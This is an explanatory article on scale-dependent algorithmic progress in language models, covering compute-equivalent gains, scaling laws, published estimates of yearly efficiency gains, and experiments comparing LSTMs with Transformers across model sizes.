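# Scale-dependent algorithmic progress and whether new AI methods can be found without frontier compute

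## What algorithmic progress means and how it is measured

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the amount of computation needed to reach a given level of performance. Language models have improved since 2019 partly because developers used far more computation to train them, and partly because developers got more out of each unit of computation by changing the models' design, training procedure and training text. Researchers differ on whether to count better text as algorithmic progress. The research group Epoch AI includes it and prefers to call the total "software progress", while other researchers hold the text fixed and count only the other improvements.

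A scale-independent method saves the same share of computation in a tiny experiment as in the largest training run. A scale-dependent method saves a share that changes with the size of the run, and in the best-known cases the share grows. If most past progress came from scale-independent methods, a university group or a company that can't buy the best chips because of export controls can get nearly all the benefit, but if most came from scale-dependent methods, the benefit goes mainly to developers who can afford very large runs.

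### Training runs, compute and loss

A neural network starts training with random values for its parameters, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside it. It receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the real text more probable. Greene (2026) describes roughly this procedure in *Compression and Intelligence*. Repeating it over a very large body of text is called pretraining. Developers then put the model through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, but they publish so little about the compute this takes that Epoch AI could not estimate a reliable trend for it. Most measurements of algorithmic progress therefore concern pretraining.

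Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) it takes. A standard model takes roughly six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens, so training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, includes a remark by Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ FLOP each. Academic experiments on algorithmic progress use far less, often between $10^{16}$ and $10^{19}$ FLOP. These figures are training compute, the amount used in one run. Research compute, the amount a laboratory uses for experiments, is counted separately.

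Loss is the usual measure of how well a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its loss on the last word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". A probability of one half gives 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The model's overall loss is the average over all the tokens, and lower is better. Some developers instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it faced ten equally likely tokens.

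The same number also measures compression, since a text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. Greene compressed news articles from 2026 with three models of the Qwen3 family. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, needed 0.80 bits for each byte of text and the largest, with 14 billion, needed 0.60. The ordinary compression program gzip needed 3.03. (Greene's figures leave out the size of the models themselves, which is far larger than the articles.)

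No model could bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, many words can follow "I really like". The loss that even a perfect predictor would have is called the irreducible loss. It depends on the text, not the model, and nobody can observe it directly, so researchers estimate it by fitting a curve to results from many training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) uses 1.9, which corresponds to a perplexity of nearly seven, and lists earlier estimates from 1.68 to 2.01 for similar web text.

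### Scaling laws

Loss falls in a regular way as runs grow. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the pattern as a power law in model size, data and compute. For compute it takes the form

$$L - L_{irr} = A \cdot C^{-\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $L_{irr}$ the irreducible loss, $C$ the training compute and $A$ a constant. The scaling exponent $\alpha$ sets how steeply the loss falls. On a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, the left-hand side (call it the excess loss) makes a straight line with slope $-\alpha$.

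The exponents are small. Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093 for a modern design at small sizes, which means that halving the excess loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute. At an exponent of 0.10, a method that cuts the excess loss by only 7 per cent helps as much as doubling the compute, which is why researchers translate loss into compute.

The exponent of such a line depends on the text and on how the tokenizer splits it, so exponents are comparable only within one experimental set-up. Gundlach and colleagues note that an influential earlier study, which used different data and a different tokenizer, found an exponent of 0.154. The power law is also fitted only to completed runs, so extending the line from $10^{17}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOP assumes that the same power law holds across that range.

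### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers express the value of a new method as a compute-equivalent gain. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) defines this gain as $C_b/C_e$, the compute used to train a baseline model divided by the compute used to train a more efficient model that performs equally well. If the baseline takes $6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP to reach a certain loss and the more efficient model takes $3 \times 10^{19}$, the gain is 2. Multiplying the gain by the compute used gives "effective compute", the amount the baseline method would have needed for the same performance. Published yearly rates of algorithmic progress are growth rates of this gain. For example, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated a roughly threefold yearly rate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

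A single ratio is enough only if the gain is the same at every level of compute. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define the gain as a function of compute, $f(C)$, such that the new method with compute $C/f(C)$ matches the old method with compute $C$. A single ratio is the value of this function at one chosen $C$. If the new method stops improving at a level of performance that the old one later passes, no amount of compute lets it match the old method above that level, so the gain is undefined there.

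Suppose an old and a new method both have a scaling exponent of 0.10, and the new one has 7 per cent less excess loss at every size. Their lines on the logarithmic plot are parallel, and the horizontal distance between them is the gain. The new method is scale-independent because the gain is a factor of 2 at both $10^{18}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP.

Now give the old method a shallower slope, 0.05, leave the new one at 0.10, and let the lines cross at $10^{18}$ FLOP. Setting the two excess losses equal and solving for the gain yields

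$$f(C) = \left(\frac{C}{10^{18}}\right)^{1 - 0.05/0.10} = \sqrt{\frac{C}{10^{18}}}$$

| Compute of the old method (FLOP) | Compute the new method needs to match it (FLOP) | Gain $f(C)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ | $10^{17}$ | 0.1 |
| $10^{18}$ | $10^{18}$ | 1 |
| $10^{20}$ | $10^{19}$ | 10 |
| $10^{22}$ | $10^{20}$ | 100 |
| $10^{24}$ | $10^{21}$ | 1,000 |

Below the crossing point, the new method needs more compute than the old one. At $10^{16}$ FLOP it needs ten times as much, so a researcher who tried it only at that size would have good reason to drop it. Sanderson and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their own small experiments, where the methods they had classed as compute-dependent hurt performance in the smaller models and made little difference in the larger ones.

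Measured progress can also rise when nobody invents anything. If training budgets grow fourfold a year, the gain in the table doubles every year because developers move down the rows. This looks like rapid algorithmic progress when measured against the old method, but there is none when measured against the new method, which everyone already uses. Gundlach and colleagues make the general point that once a scale-dependent method is involved, the rate of progress depends on the baseline the researcher picks.

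Researchers measure algorithmic progress with observational or experimental studies. Observational studies collect past models and, as Epoch AI explains, need each model's training compute, performance and release date. They can include frontier runs, meaning runs about as large as the largest of their day, but they cannot vary one thing at a time, and developers often keep the compute secret. Experimental studies train new models. In an ablation, researchers remove or revert one component and measure how much more compute the model needs to reach the same loss. This isolates the component's effect, at model sizes a university can afford to train.

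Performance is hard to measure consistently. Loss depends on the tokenizer and the dataset, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, so losses from different developers are hard to compare. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) wanted to compare training texts from different years, so they could not use loss. They scored their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, which gave noisier results. In November 2026, OpenAI published a loss record for its own models, all measured on the same held-out code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. But the record plots loss against dates. Raschka would like to see it plotted against FLOP,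 and without that nobody outside the company can say how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods or data.

### LSTMs and Transformers

The standard example of a scale-dependent change is the move from LSTMs to Transformers. The LSTM (long short-term memory) dates from 1997 and was the leading design for language modelling until about 2017. It processes text one token at a time and carries a memory, a list of numbers of fixed length, from each token to the next. Learned gates set how much of the old memory to keep, how much of the new token to write into it and how much to pass on to the prediction. Everything the network retains from earlier text has to fit into that list. Each update to the memory also depends on the previous one, so a text of $n$ tokens needs $n$ successive steps. Graphics chips, which do thousands of calculations at once, can process many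 texts in parallel but not the tokens within a single text.

The Transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, relies on attention instead of a running memory. For each token, the network computes a weight for every earlier token and combines information from all of them in proportion to the weights, so a word can draw directly on another word hundreds of positions back. During training, the whole text is already available, so the program can compute the predictions for all positions at the same time, masking the tokens that come after each position. The number of successive steps depends on the number of layers, not the length of the text. However, every token has to be compared with every earlier one, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the comparisons.

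Parallel training saves time but does not in itself save FLOP, so measures of FLOP savings miss it. It makes very large runs practical, because an LSTM of the same size would leave most of a big cluster idle. Patel and Han think model research in general contributes mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable, rather than by reaching the same performance with fewer operations. The Transformer also has an advantage in FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues found widens as runs grow. In small models the overhead of attention counts against it, and Sanderson and colleagues cite a study of speech models in which small LSTMs were more efficient.

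### Using, discovering and confirming a method

A method that "needs a lot of compute" can need it for use, discovery, or confirmation. Using a method means training a model with it at a size where it is worth using. Discovering it means having the idea and getting some first sign that it works. Confirming it means showing that the gain will hold at frontier scale before a developer commits a frontier run to it. Sanderson and colleagues' label "compute-dependent" refers to the scale at which a method's main benefits appear, and they allow that people may often first identify such methods in small experiments.

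The invented pair illustrates how finding a method can take far less compute than benefiting from it. The new method beats the old one only above $10^{18}$ FLOP, but a researcher with much less compute could still run a scaling ladder, a series of runs of increasing size, on both methods. The new method's excess loss would be 41 per cent higher than the old one's at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 12 per cent higher at $10^{17}$. It does worse at every size tested, but the gap shrinks steadily, and extending the two trend lines puts the crossing at $10^{18}$. If the lines stay straight, the researcher will have found and largely confirmed a scale-dependent method without ever training a model in which it helps. The forecast is worthless if the lines bend, and only a large run can then show whether the new method overtakes the old one.

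Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many changes that look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale. Epoch AI quotes him in arguing that compute limits progress at the stage of confirming that a method works. It adds that reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, even if someone had thought of it then. Gundlach and colleagues worry that a useful method could look modest or harmful in small runs, so that nobody ever scales it up.

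Researchers disagree about where the measured algorithmic gains of the past decade came from. Some estimates treat them as a steady stream of improvements that would have helped at any scale. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of them to a very few scale-dependent changes, which became more valuable as compute budgets grew. Patel and Han attribute the larger share to better training data, at least in small runs.

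The other dispute is about how much compute it takes to find the next method, and resolving the historical question would not resolve it. The Transformer's gain grows with scale, but that alone does not show how much compute its inventors needed to find it, or how large a run another laboratory would need before trusting a successor. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that limits on hardware would slow progress without stopping it, since anyone with modest resources could still pursue scale-independent methods. Gundlach and colleagues think that a cap on compute would hinder both the discovery and the use of new methods. Much of their disagreement is about what it takes to confirm that a method works, and how well a series of small runs of increasing size predicts the result of a large one.

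## The view that methods improve at a steady rate at every scale

Most published estimates of algorithmic progress treat better methods as a multiplier on training compute that grows by about the same factor every year. On this view, researchers keep finding improvements that work equally well at every scale. If the multiplier triples every year, a run of $10^{18}$ FLOP and a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP would each match a run three times larger that used the previous year's methods.

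The evidence for this view is that several kinds of measurement give rates of improvement of several-fold a year, and that a formula with a constant yearly rate predicts the performance of past models about as well as more complicated formulas do.

### The image-recognition estimate

The approach goes back to image recognition. For *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) compared newer designs with AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. They retrained the newer designs, mostly from existing open-source code, and counted the FLOP each one needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019 the most efficient design needed 1/44 as much compute as AlexNet, so the compute required had halved every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years, would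 have given an 11-fold improvement.

Hernandez and Brown report that most researchers found the gains surprisingly high and regular. They cite a similar trend in an older field, where commercial software for a class of optimisation problems doubled in speed about every 13 months for 21 years.

But their figure depends on the target. AlexNet had nearly all of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold rather than 44-fold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* shows that the choice of benchmark and target can change the estimated pace by about tenfold. An old design can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so newer designs seem to add little. The old design may be unable to reach a hard target at any affordable size, so nearly all the gain looks algorithmic. *Algorithmic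 progress in computer vision* (2022) replaced the single target with a statistical formula relating performance to compute and year, and found a slightly shorter halving time.

### How the 2024 estimate for language models works

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied the statistical approach to text in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 400 models that researchers had tested on WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, or on the older Penn Treebank. About 231 of these came with the perplexity, publication date, parameter count and amount of training text that the analysis needed. The models date from 2012 to 2023.

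The starting point was a scaling law with separate terms for the size of the model and the amount of text:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, $E$ the irreducible loss, and the other letters are constants. The researchers then assumed that better methods act as if they enlarged both the model and the dataset. A model with $D$ tokens in year $Y$ performs as if it had

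$$D_{\text{eff}} = D \cdot e^{g_D (Y - Y_0)}$$

tokens, where $Y_0$ is a reference year and $g_D$ the yearly growth rate. Parameters get the same treatment with their own rate, $g_N$. Both rates are the same for every model, whatever its size and whoever trained it.

With these terms in the formula, loss falls with more resources and with time. Dividing the estimated effect of time by the estimated effect of resources gives the rate of progress. For data, the estimated exponent was 0.040 and the effect of time was 0.036 a year, which gives $g_D = 0.90$, so a year of progress was worth about $e^{0.90} \approx 2.5$ times as much data. The same division for parameters gives only about 6 per cent a year. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two gains multiply to 2.6 a year, which halves the required compute every 8.7 months. The researchers refitted the formula to many resampled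 versions of their data and got a median of 8.4 months. The published version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* rounds this to 8 months, with a 90 per cent interval of roughly 2 to 22 months, equivalent to yearly gains of 64-fold to 1.5-fold.

The split between data and parameters is unreliable because a higher estimate for one goes with a lower estimate for the other, and only the combined rate is stable. The formula also cannot separate better text from better use of the same text, so the 8-month figure includes both.

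Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. Their chosen version, with a constant yearly rate, explained about 91 per cent of the variation in the left-out models. Versions with other kinds of scaling exponent, including exponents that change over time, explained between 88 and 91 per cent. This is the best statistical evidence for a steady rate, since the data don't require a more complicated formula. But because the scores are so close, these 231 noisy data points can't rule one out either.

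The estimated rate, compounded from 2014 to 2023, implies a compute saving of about 22,000-fold, though the researchers observed no saving as large as 10,000-fold in their data. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so by this estimate larger runs contributed more than better methods. In a separate analysis of the gains between pairs of well-known models, the researchers attributed 60 to 95 per cent to scaling and 5 to 40 per cent to algorithms.

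### Tracking the cheapest model that reaches a score

The alternative is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fit a line to their compute over time. This method needs no scaling law. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried it as a check and found that the compute needed halved every 5.9 months for GPT-2's level of performance, 6.9 months for Gopher's and 14.9 months for Megatron-LM's. They preferred the statistical formula because these halving times varied so much with the reference model.

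Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, used this method as his main one in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He applied it to models from 2023 to 2025, scored on an index that averages ten benchmarks. The median rate across score levels was 16-fold a year, and the average was 57-fold when he weighted each level by his own judgement of its reliability. As a check, he compared two models that the Chinese developer Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the compute.

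A single model can badly distort such lines. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, reached a similar score and used about a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain every month, or about 244 million-fold a year. Scher's rates ranged from twofold a year at one score level to about 30,000-fold at another. A commenter suspected that two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16, and the commenter withdrew the objection.

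The two approaches also measure different things. Scher measured catch-up, or how fast the cost of an already achieved capability falls. Developers who are catching up can use distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, and they know the target is reachable. A developer trying to be the first to reach a new level of performance has neither advantage.

### What the later estimates count

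Two more studies from 2025 used statistical formulas with newer measures of performance. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one capability scale. They assumed that capability rises by a fixed amount, $k$, with each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, and that better methods raise the whole line without changing its slope. They set $k$ at 0.168, the average from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within each generation differ in size but share a training recipe. Among frontier models, the line rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying training compute by $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year.

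Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured performance by time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time. They calculated how fast effective compute must have grown to explain the growth in time horizons, subtracted the growth in actual compute, and attributed the rest, 3.5-fold a year, to methods.

Epoch AI collected all four estimates in 2026:

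| Estimate | Measure of performance | What it counts | Yearly gain | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss on Wikipedia and Penn Treebank text, 2012–2023 | Pretraining only, better text included | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of software tasks | Some gains from post-training | 3.5 | 2 to 40 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined scale of 38 benchmarks | Some post-training; known distilled models left out | 6 | 2 to 50 |
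| Scher | Average of ten benchmarks, 2023–2025 | Some post-training; distilled models kept in | 20 | 2 to 200 |

Scher's 20 is his overall judgement, with an 80 per cent interval, while the others are statistical estimates. The rates are higher in studies that count more kinds of improvement, so part of the spread comes from differences in what the researchers measured. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI survey and is a lead author of two of the studies, guesses that the rate is about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50.

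Some of the agreement between estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three figures that correspond to halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months. One is the 2024 estimate, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one is based on the falling prices that developers charge for using models, which don't measure training compute. Still, nearly all the evidence points to a gain of several-fold a year. In a simple comparison by Epoch AI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did far better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with about the same training compute, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

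### Whether the rate is constant over time

The 2024 formula assumes one rate of progress for all eleven years. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tested this assumption by letting the rate change once, at the start of a chosen year between 2016 and 2020. Only a break in 2017 made a marked difference. Estimated progress was also slightly faster after the other dates, but the researchers had too little data to detect a modest change.

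The latest data look much less steady. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the OpenAI loss record, which Pachocki (2026) published in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Compute also changed, so the faster fall may not mean that methods improved faster. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for about two years, then released two years of ordinary research together with a delayed increase in compute. If so, methods could have improved steadily even though the models that used them were released close together.

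Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four benchmark measures and traced it to reasoning models. The gain came mostly from post-training, which the 2024 estimate leaves out, so pretraining methods may still have improved at a constant rate.

### Whether all laboratories are equally good

A formula in which the quality of methods depends only on the date implies that every laboratory has equally good methods at any moment. Ho concedes in the Epoch AI survey that this is clearly false. Whitfill (2025) explains in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that how much compute laboratories choose to use may depend on how good their methods are. If so, using the formula would attribute to compute differences that came from methods, or the reverse.

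Suppose that each doubling of compute lowers the loss by one step, and that methods at every scale improve fourfold a year, which lowers it by two steps. A large laboratory uses 16 times as much compute as a small one, or four doublings, so if their methods are equally good, its loss is four steps lower. An analyst who compares the two laboratories will correctly conclude that a doubling lowers the loss by one step, and that the next year's two-step improvement from methods equals two doublings of compute, or a fourfold improvement.

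But if the large laboratory's methods are also twice as efficient, its loss is five steps lower. The analyst, who assumes equal methods, attributes all five steps to the four doublings of compute and concludes that each doubling lowers loss by 1.25 steps. Next year's two-step improvement then looks like only 1.6 doublings, or threefold progress. The table includes the opposite case.

| Large laboratory's methods | Its lead in loss | Apparent value of a doubling | Estimated yearly gain (true gain 4) |
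|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as efficient | 5 steps | 1.25 steps | 3.0 |
| Equally efficient | 4 steps | 1 step | 4.0 |
| Half as efficient | 3 steps | 0.75 steps | 6.3 |

So the published rates are too low if better-resourced laboratories also have better methods, and too high only if better methods go with less compute. Whitfill finds both patterns plausible. Companies with the largest datasets probably also have strong engineering, but a company with better methods can release a leading model without scaling up as far as its rivals. The commenter on Scher's post thought that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 fit the second pattern, with their developers spending heavily on compute to make up for inefficient methods.

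Whitfill simulated the bias with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and a true rate of 45 per cent a year. The estimated rate was 16.5 per cent when the correlation between the amount of data and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was minus 0.5. The exact figures depend on how much Whitfill assumed laboratories differ.

The only evidence on the direction of the bias suggests that the published rate is too high. Experiments that vary only the amount of data give a data exponent of about 0.37, whereas the 2024 fit gave 0.04. If the experimental value is right and the effect of time stays at 0.036 a year, data efficiency improves by about 10 per cent a year instead of 2.5-fold.

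Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and selection bias may not be the main cause of the gap. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from the range of model sizes in their data. They also left out the irreducible loss, which can make a fitted curve look flatter, although they got similar exponents when they included it. Still, the estimate can move from 2.5-fold to 10 per cent when one poorly measured exponent changes, so it is a weak basis for precise claims. Whitfill proposes running experiments in which the researcher sets the compute, or finding cases where compute varied for reasons unrelated to the quality of methods.

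### Whether the curves shift in parallel

In the formulas behind both 2025 estimates and the 2024 one, better methods shift the scaling curve but don't change its slope. Some evidence supports this. Whitfill and colleagues plotted time horizon against training compute for the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, and a single shared slope explained about 91 per cent of the variation within the families. But both families are recent Transformers, so their similar slopes provide little evidence about older designs.

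Ho, Denain and colleagues found different slopes for the three Llama generations (0.18, 0.20 and 0.12). The newest generation gained least from extra compute, the opposite of what one would expect if newer methods helped more in large runs. The researchers could not explain the low slope and distrust it, but they kept it in their analysis. Using it alone would raise their estimate from 6-fold to about 20-fold a year. They say they assumed scale-independence because they had too little data to test it.

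The 2024 study gives the Transformer a compute-equivalent gain of 6.6 at $10^{22}$ FLOP and 7.2 at $10^{25}$. These figures are close because the researchers' formula assumes that the Transformer cuts loss by the same proportion at every size, so they do not support a constant gain. A regular yearly trend does not show that methods improve steadily at every scale either, since a single scale-dependent method can produce one as budgets grow. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes this error as mistaking one method's growing advantage for a series of new methods.

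The difference matters most for small budgets. If the 22,000-fold saving held at every size, a university with $10^{18}$ FLOP could now match a 2014 method trained with about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. The data contain no such pair, and researchers in 2014 are unlikely to have trained anything that large. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues warn that some recent innovations may bring little or no benefit in runs much smaller than today's, and they do not present their estimate as evidence that very small models can match much larger ones.

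## The view that most of the gain came from methods that pay off at scale

Gundlach and colleagues, a group based mainly at MIT, put old training methods back into a small model and lost less than a factor of ten in efficiency. Adding published estimates for improvements they could not test themselves brought the total to less than a hundredfold. The steady-rate formula implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, and most of it should have shown up in the small model if the gain were the same at every scale. The group concluded that most of the difference came from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which saves little compute in a tiny model and a great deal in a large one.

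The group released the paper in November 2025, and ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted it for 2026. The first version accounted for a total gain of 6,930-fold by 2023. The latest version lowers that to 3,360-fold, though the conference abstract still gives the earlier figure.

### Putting the old methods back

The baseline was a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on C4, a public collection of web text. The researchers swapped one component at a time for an older one, retuned the learning rate (which sets the size of each parameter update) and measured the compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose 5.3 because it was the lowest loss that all the altered models could reach. A loss of 5.3 is a perplexity of about 200, so these are very weak models.

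| Component | Older choice | Newer choice | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function, the non-linear step inside each layer | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Position encoding, which tells the model the order of the tokens | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44 |
| Place of normalisation, which keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range | After each block | Before each block | 1.87 |
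| Formula for normalisation | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Schedule for changing the learning rate during training | Inverse square-root or linear decay | Cosine decay | Under 1.05 |
| Optimiser, the rule for updating parameters | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 |

No single change reaches a factor of 2. Gundlach and colleagues also found that papers introducing these methods reported considerably larger gains than later papers comparing several methods side by side. An inventor has more reason to tune the new method carefully than the old one.

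The optimiser result shows how much tuning can matter. SGD, the older and simpler rule, did very badly with more than 128 text sequences per update. With 64 sequences and settings from a recent study, the gap to AdamW shrank to 1.67. A researcher who had tried only the larger batches would have credited AdamW with a much bigger gain.

### Gains that do not multiply

Estimates of algorithmic progress often assume that separate gains multiply, so that a twofold and a threefold improvement together give a sixfold one. The researchers tested this by comparing their LSTM with the modern Transformer at the same loss of 5.3. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from the LSTM to an early Transformer, predicts a factor of 21.7, but the measured factor was 7.9.

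The first version of the paper also compared a modern Transformer with a "retro" one, in which the researchers reverted the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule all at once. The modern model was only 1.33 times as efficient, although the separate gains from these changes multiply to 3.43.

Their explanation is that the parts of a model suit each other. An old engine may run worse in a modern car than in its original one, so comparing the old and new engines only in the modern car makes the new engine look better than it is. Adam, a close relative of AdamW, helps Transformers a good deal, yet most of the best LSTMs used SGD or another older optimizer. Reverting one component of a modern Transformer therefore measures the benefit of the newer component plus the harm from the mismatch, and multiplying several such measurements counts the mismatches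 several times.

The size of the shortfall depends on the method of comparison. The factor of 1.33 compares lines fitted to many runs. When the researchers compared individual runs instead, the modern Transformer was 2.7 times as efficient as the retro one, much closer to the predicted 3.43. The LSTM comparison changed little, from 6.28 to 5.9 in the first version, so the evidence for a shortfall there is stronger.

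### Training both designs at several sizes

An ablation at one model size cannot show whether a gain grows with scale, so Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at eight widths each. The Transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 11.2 million. Each LSTM had a single layer, because that worked best for models of about this size. They trained every model on 40 tokens of C4 text per parameter, in sequences of 128 tokens. All the experiments ran on eight V100 graphics chips, which date from 2017.

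A badly chosen learning rate can make a good design look poor, so the researchers tried a wide range of learning rates at four or more sizes of each design, then searched more finely around the best values. They fitted a trend to the results and used it to set the learning rate at the remaining sizes. They put the same effort into tuning the LSTM as the Transformers.

For each model design, they recorded the loss of every run at successive amounts of compute and kept only the lowest loss at each amount. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the points from $10^{16}$ FLOP upwards. They also fitted the irreducible loss separately for each design, and every estimate was close to 1.9, as expected if irreducible loss is a property of the text.

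The scaling exponent was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so halving the excess loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute with the Transformer and about 31,000 times as much with the LSTM. The gap also grew within the experiment, where the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

Nothing else the researchers tested showed this pattern. The retro and modern Transformers had nearly the same exponent, and so did Transformers trained with SGD and with AdamW. These results suggest that the changes in the table above are scale-independent, at least for models of up to 29 million parameters. The researchers did not test every component separately across a range of sizes. They argue that if reverting four of them together does not change the exponent, none of them is likely to change it much on its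 own.

### The gain as a function of compute

The two fitted lines give an explicit gain function. Writing $C$ for compute in FLOP, the fits are

$$L_{\text{LSTM}} - 1.9 = 39.7\,C^{-0.067} \qquad\qquad L_{\text{Transformer}} - 1.9 = 86.2\,C^{-0.093}$$

With $C$ as the LSTM's compute, setting the two excess losses equal gives

$$86.2\left(\frac{C}{f(C)}\right)^{-0.093} = 39.7\,C^{-0.067}$$

Solving for the Transformer's compute, $C/f(C)$, means dividing by 39.7 and raising both sides to the power $1/0.093$:

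$$\frac{C}{f(C)} = \left(\frac{86.2}{39.7}\right)^{1/0.093} C^{\,0.067/0.093} \approx 4{,}170\;C^{0.72}$$

and so

$$f(C) \approx \frac{C^{0.28}}{4{,}170}$$

The power of 0.28 comes from the ratio of the slopes. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by $10^{0.28}$, or about 1.9.

| Compute of the LSTM (FLOP) | Compute a Transformer needs to match it (FLOP) | Gain $f(C)$ |
|---|---|---|
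| $10^{16}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ | 7 |
| $10^{18}$ | $3.9 \times 10^{16}$ | 26 |
| $10^{20}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{18}$ | 94 |
| $10^{22}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{19}$ | 340 |
| $10^{24}$ | $8.1 \times 10^{20}$ | 1,230 |

The lines cross where $f(C) = 1$, at about $10^{13}$ FLOP. Below that an LSTM would be the better choice, though a run of that size is too small to produce a useful language model. In the invented example the crossing was at $10^{18}$ FLOP, but here the Transformer was already ahead at every size the researchers measured. Someone with a single graphics chip could have seen that it had an advantage and that the advantage grew with compute.

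The gain is much larger when measured starting from the Transformer. By the same two equations, an LSTM would need about $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to match a Transformer trained with $10^{22}$ FLOP, a ratio of roughly 3,000 rather than 340. Both ratios are correct. They differ because the LSTM in the second comparison has to be far larger, and the gain is higher at that size. Gundlach and colleagues also start from the Transformer when they count their totals, so their 3,360 is not comparable with the figures in the table. The ratio is also so sensitive to the slopes that rounding the two exponents to three decimal places can change it by a factor of about two in either direction.

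### Earlier evidence on slopes

Speech researchers had found a similar result four years earlier. Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, trained LSTMs and Transformers at Amazon on up to 23,000 hours of voice commands. The models took a stretch of audio as input and predicted the next ten frames, each a hundredth of a second long. As with text, the lowest loss for a given amount of compute followed a power law above a floor, and the floor was the same for both designs.

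The exponents were 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the Transformer. Halving the reducible part of the loss took about 64 times as much compute with an LSTM and 34 times as much with a Transformer. The LSTM did better at small model sizes, but Droppo and Elibol expected the Transformer to overtake it if the trends continued.

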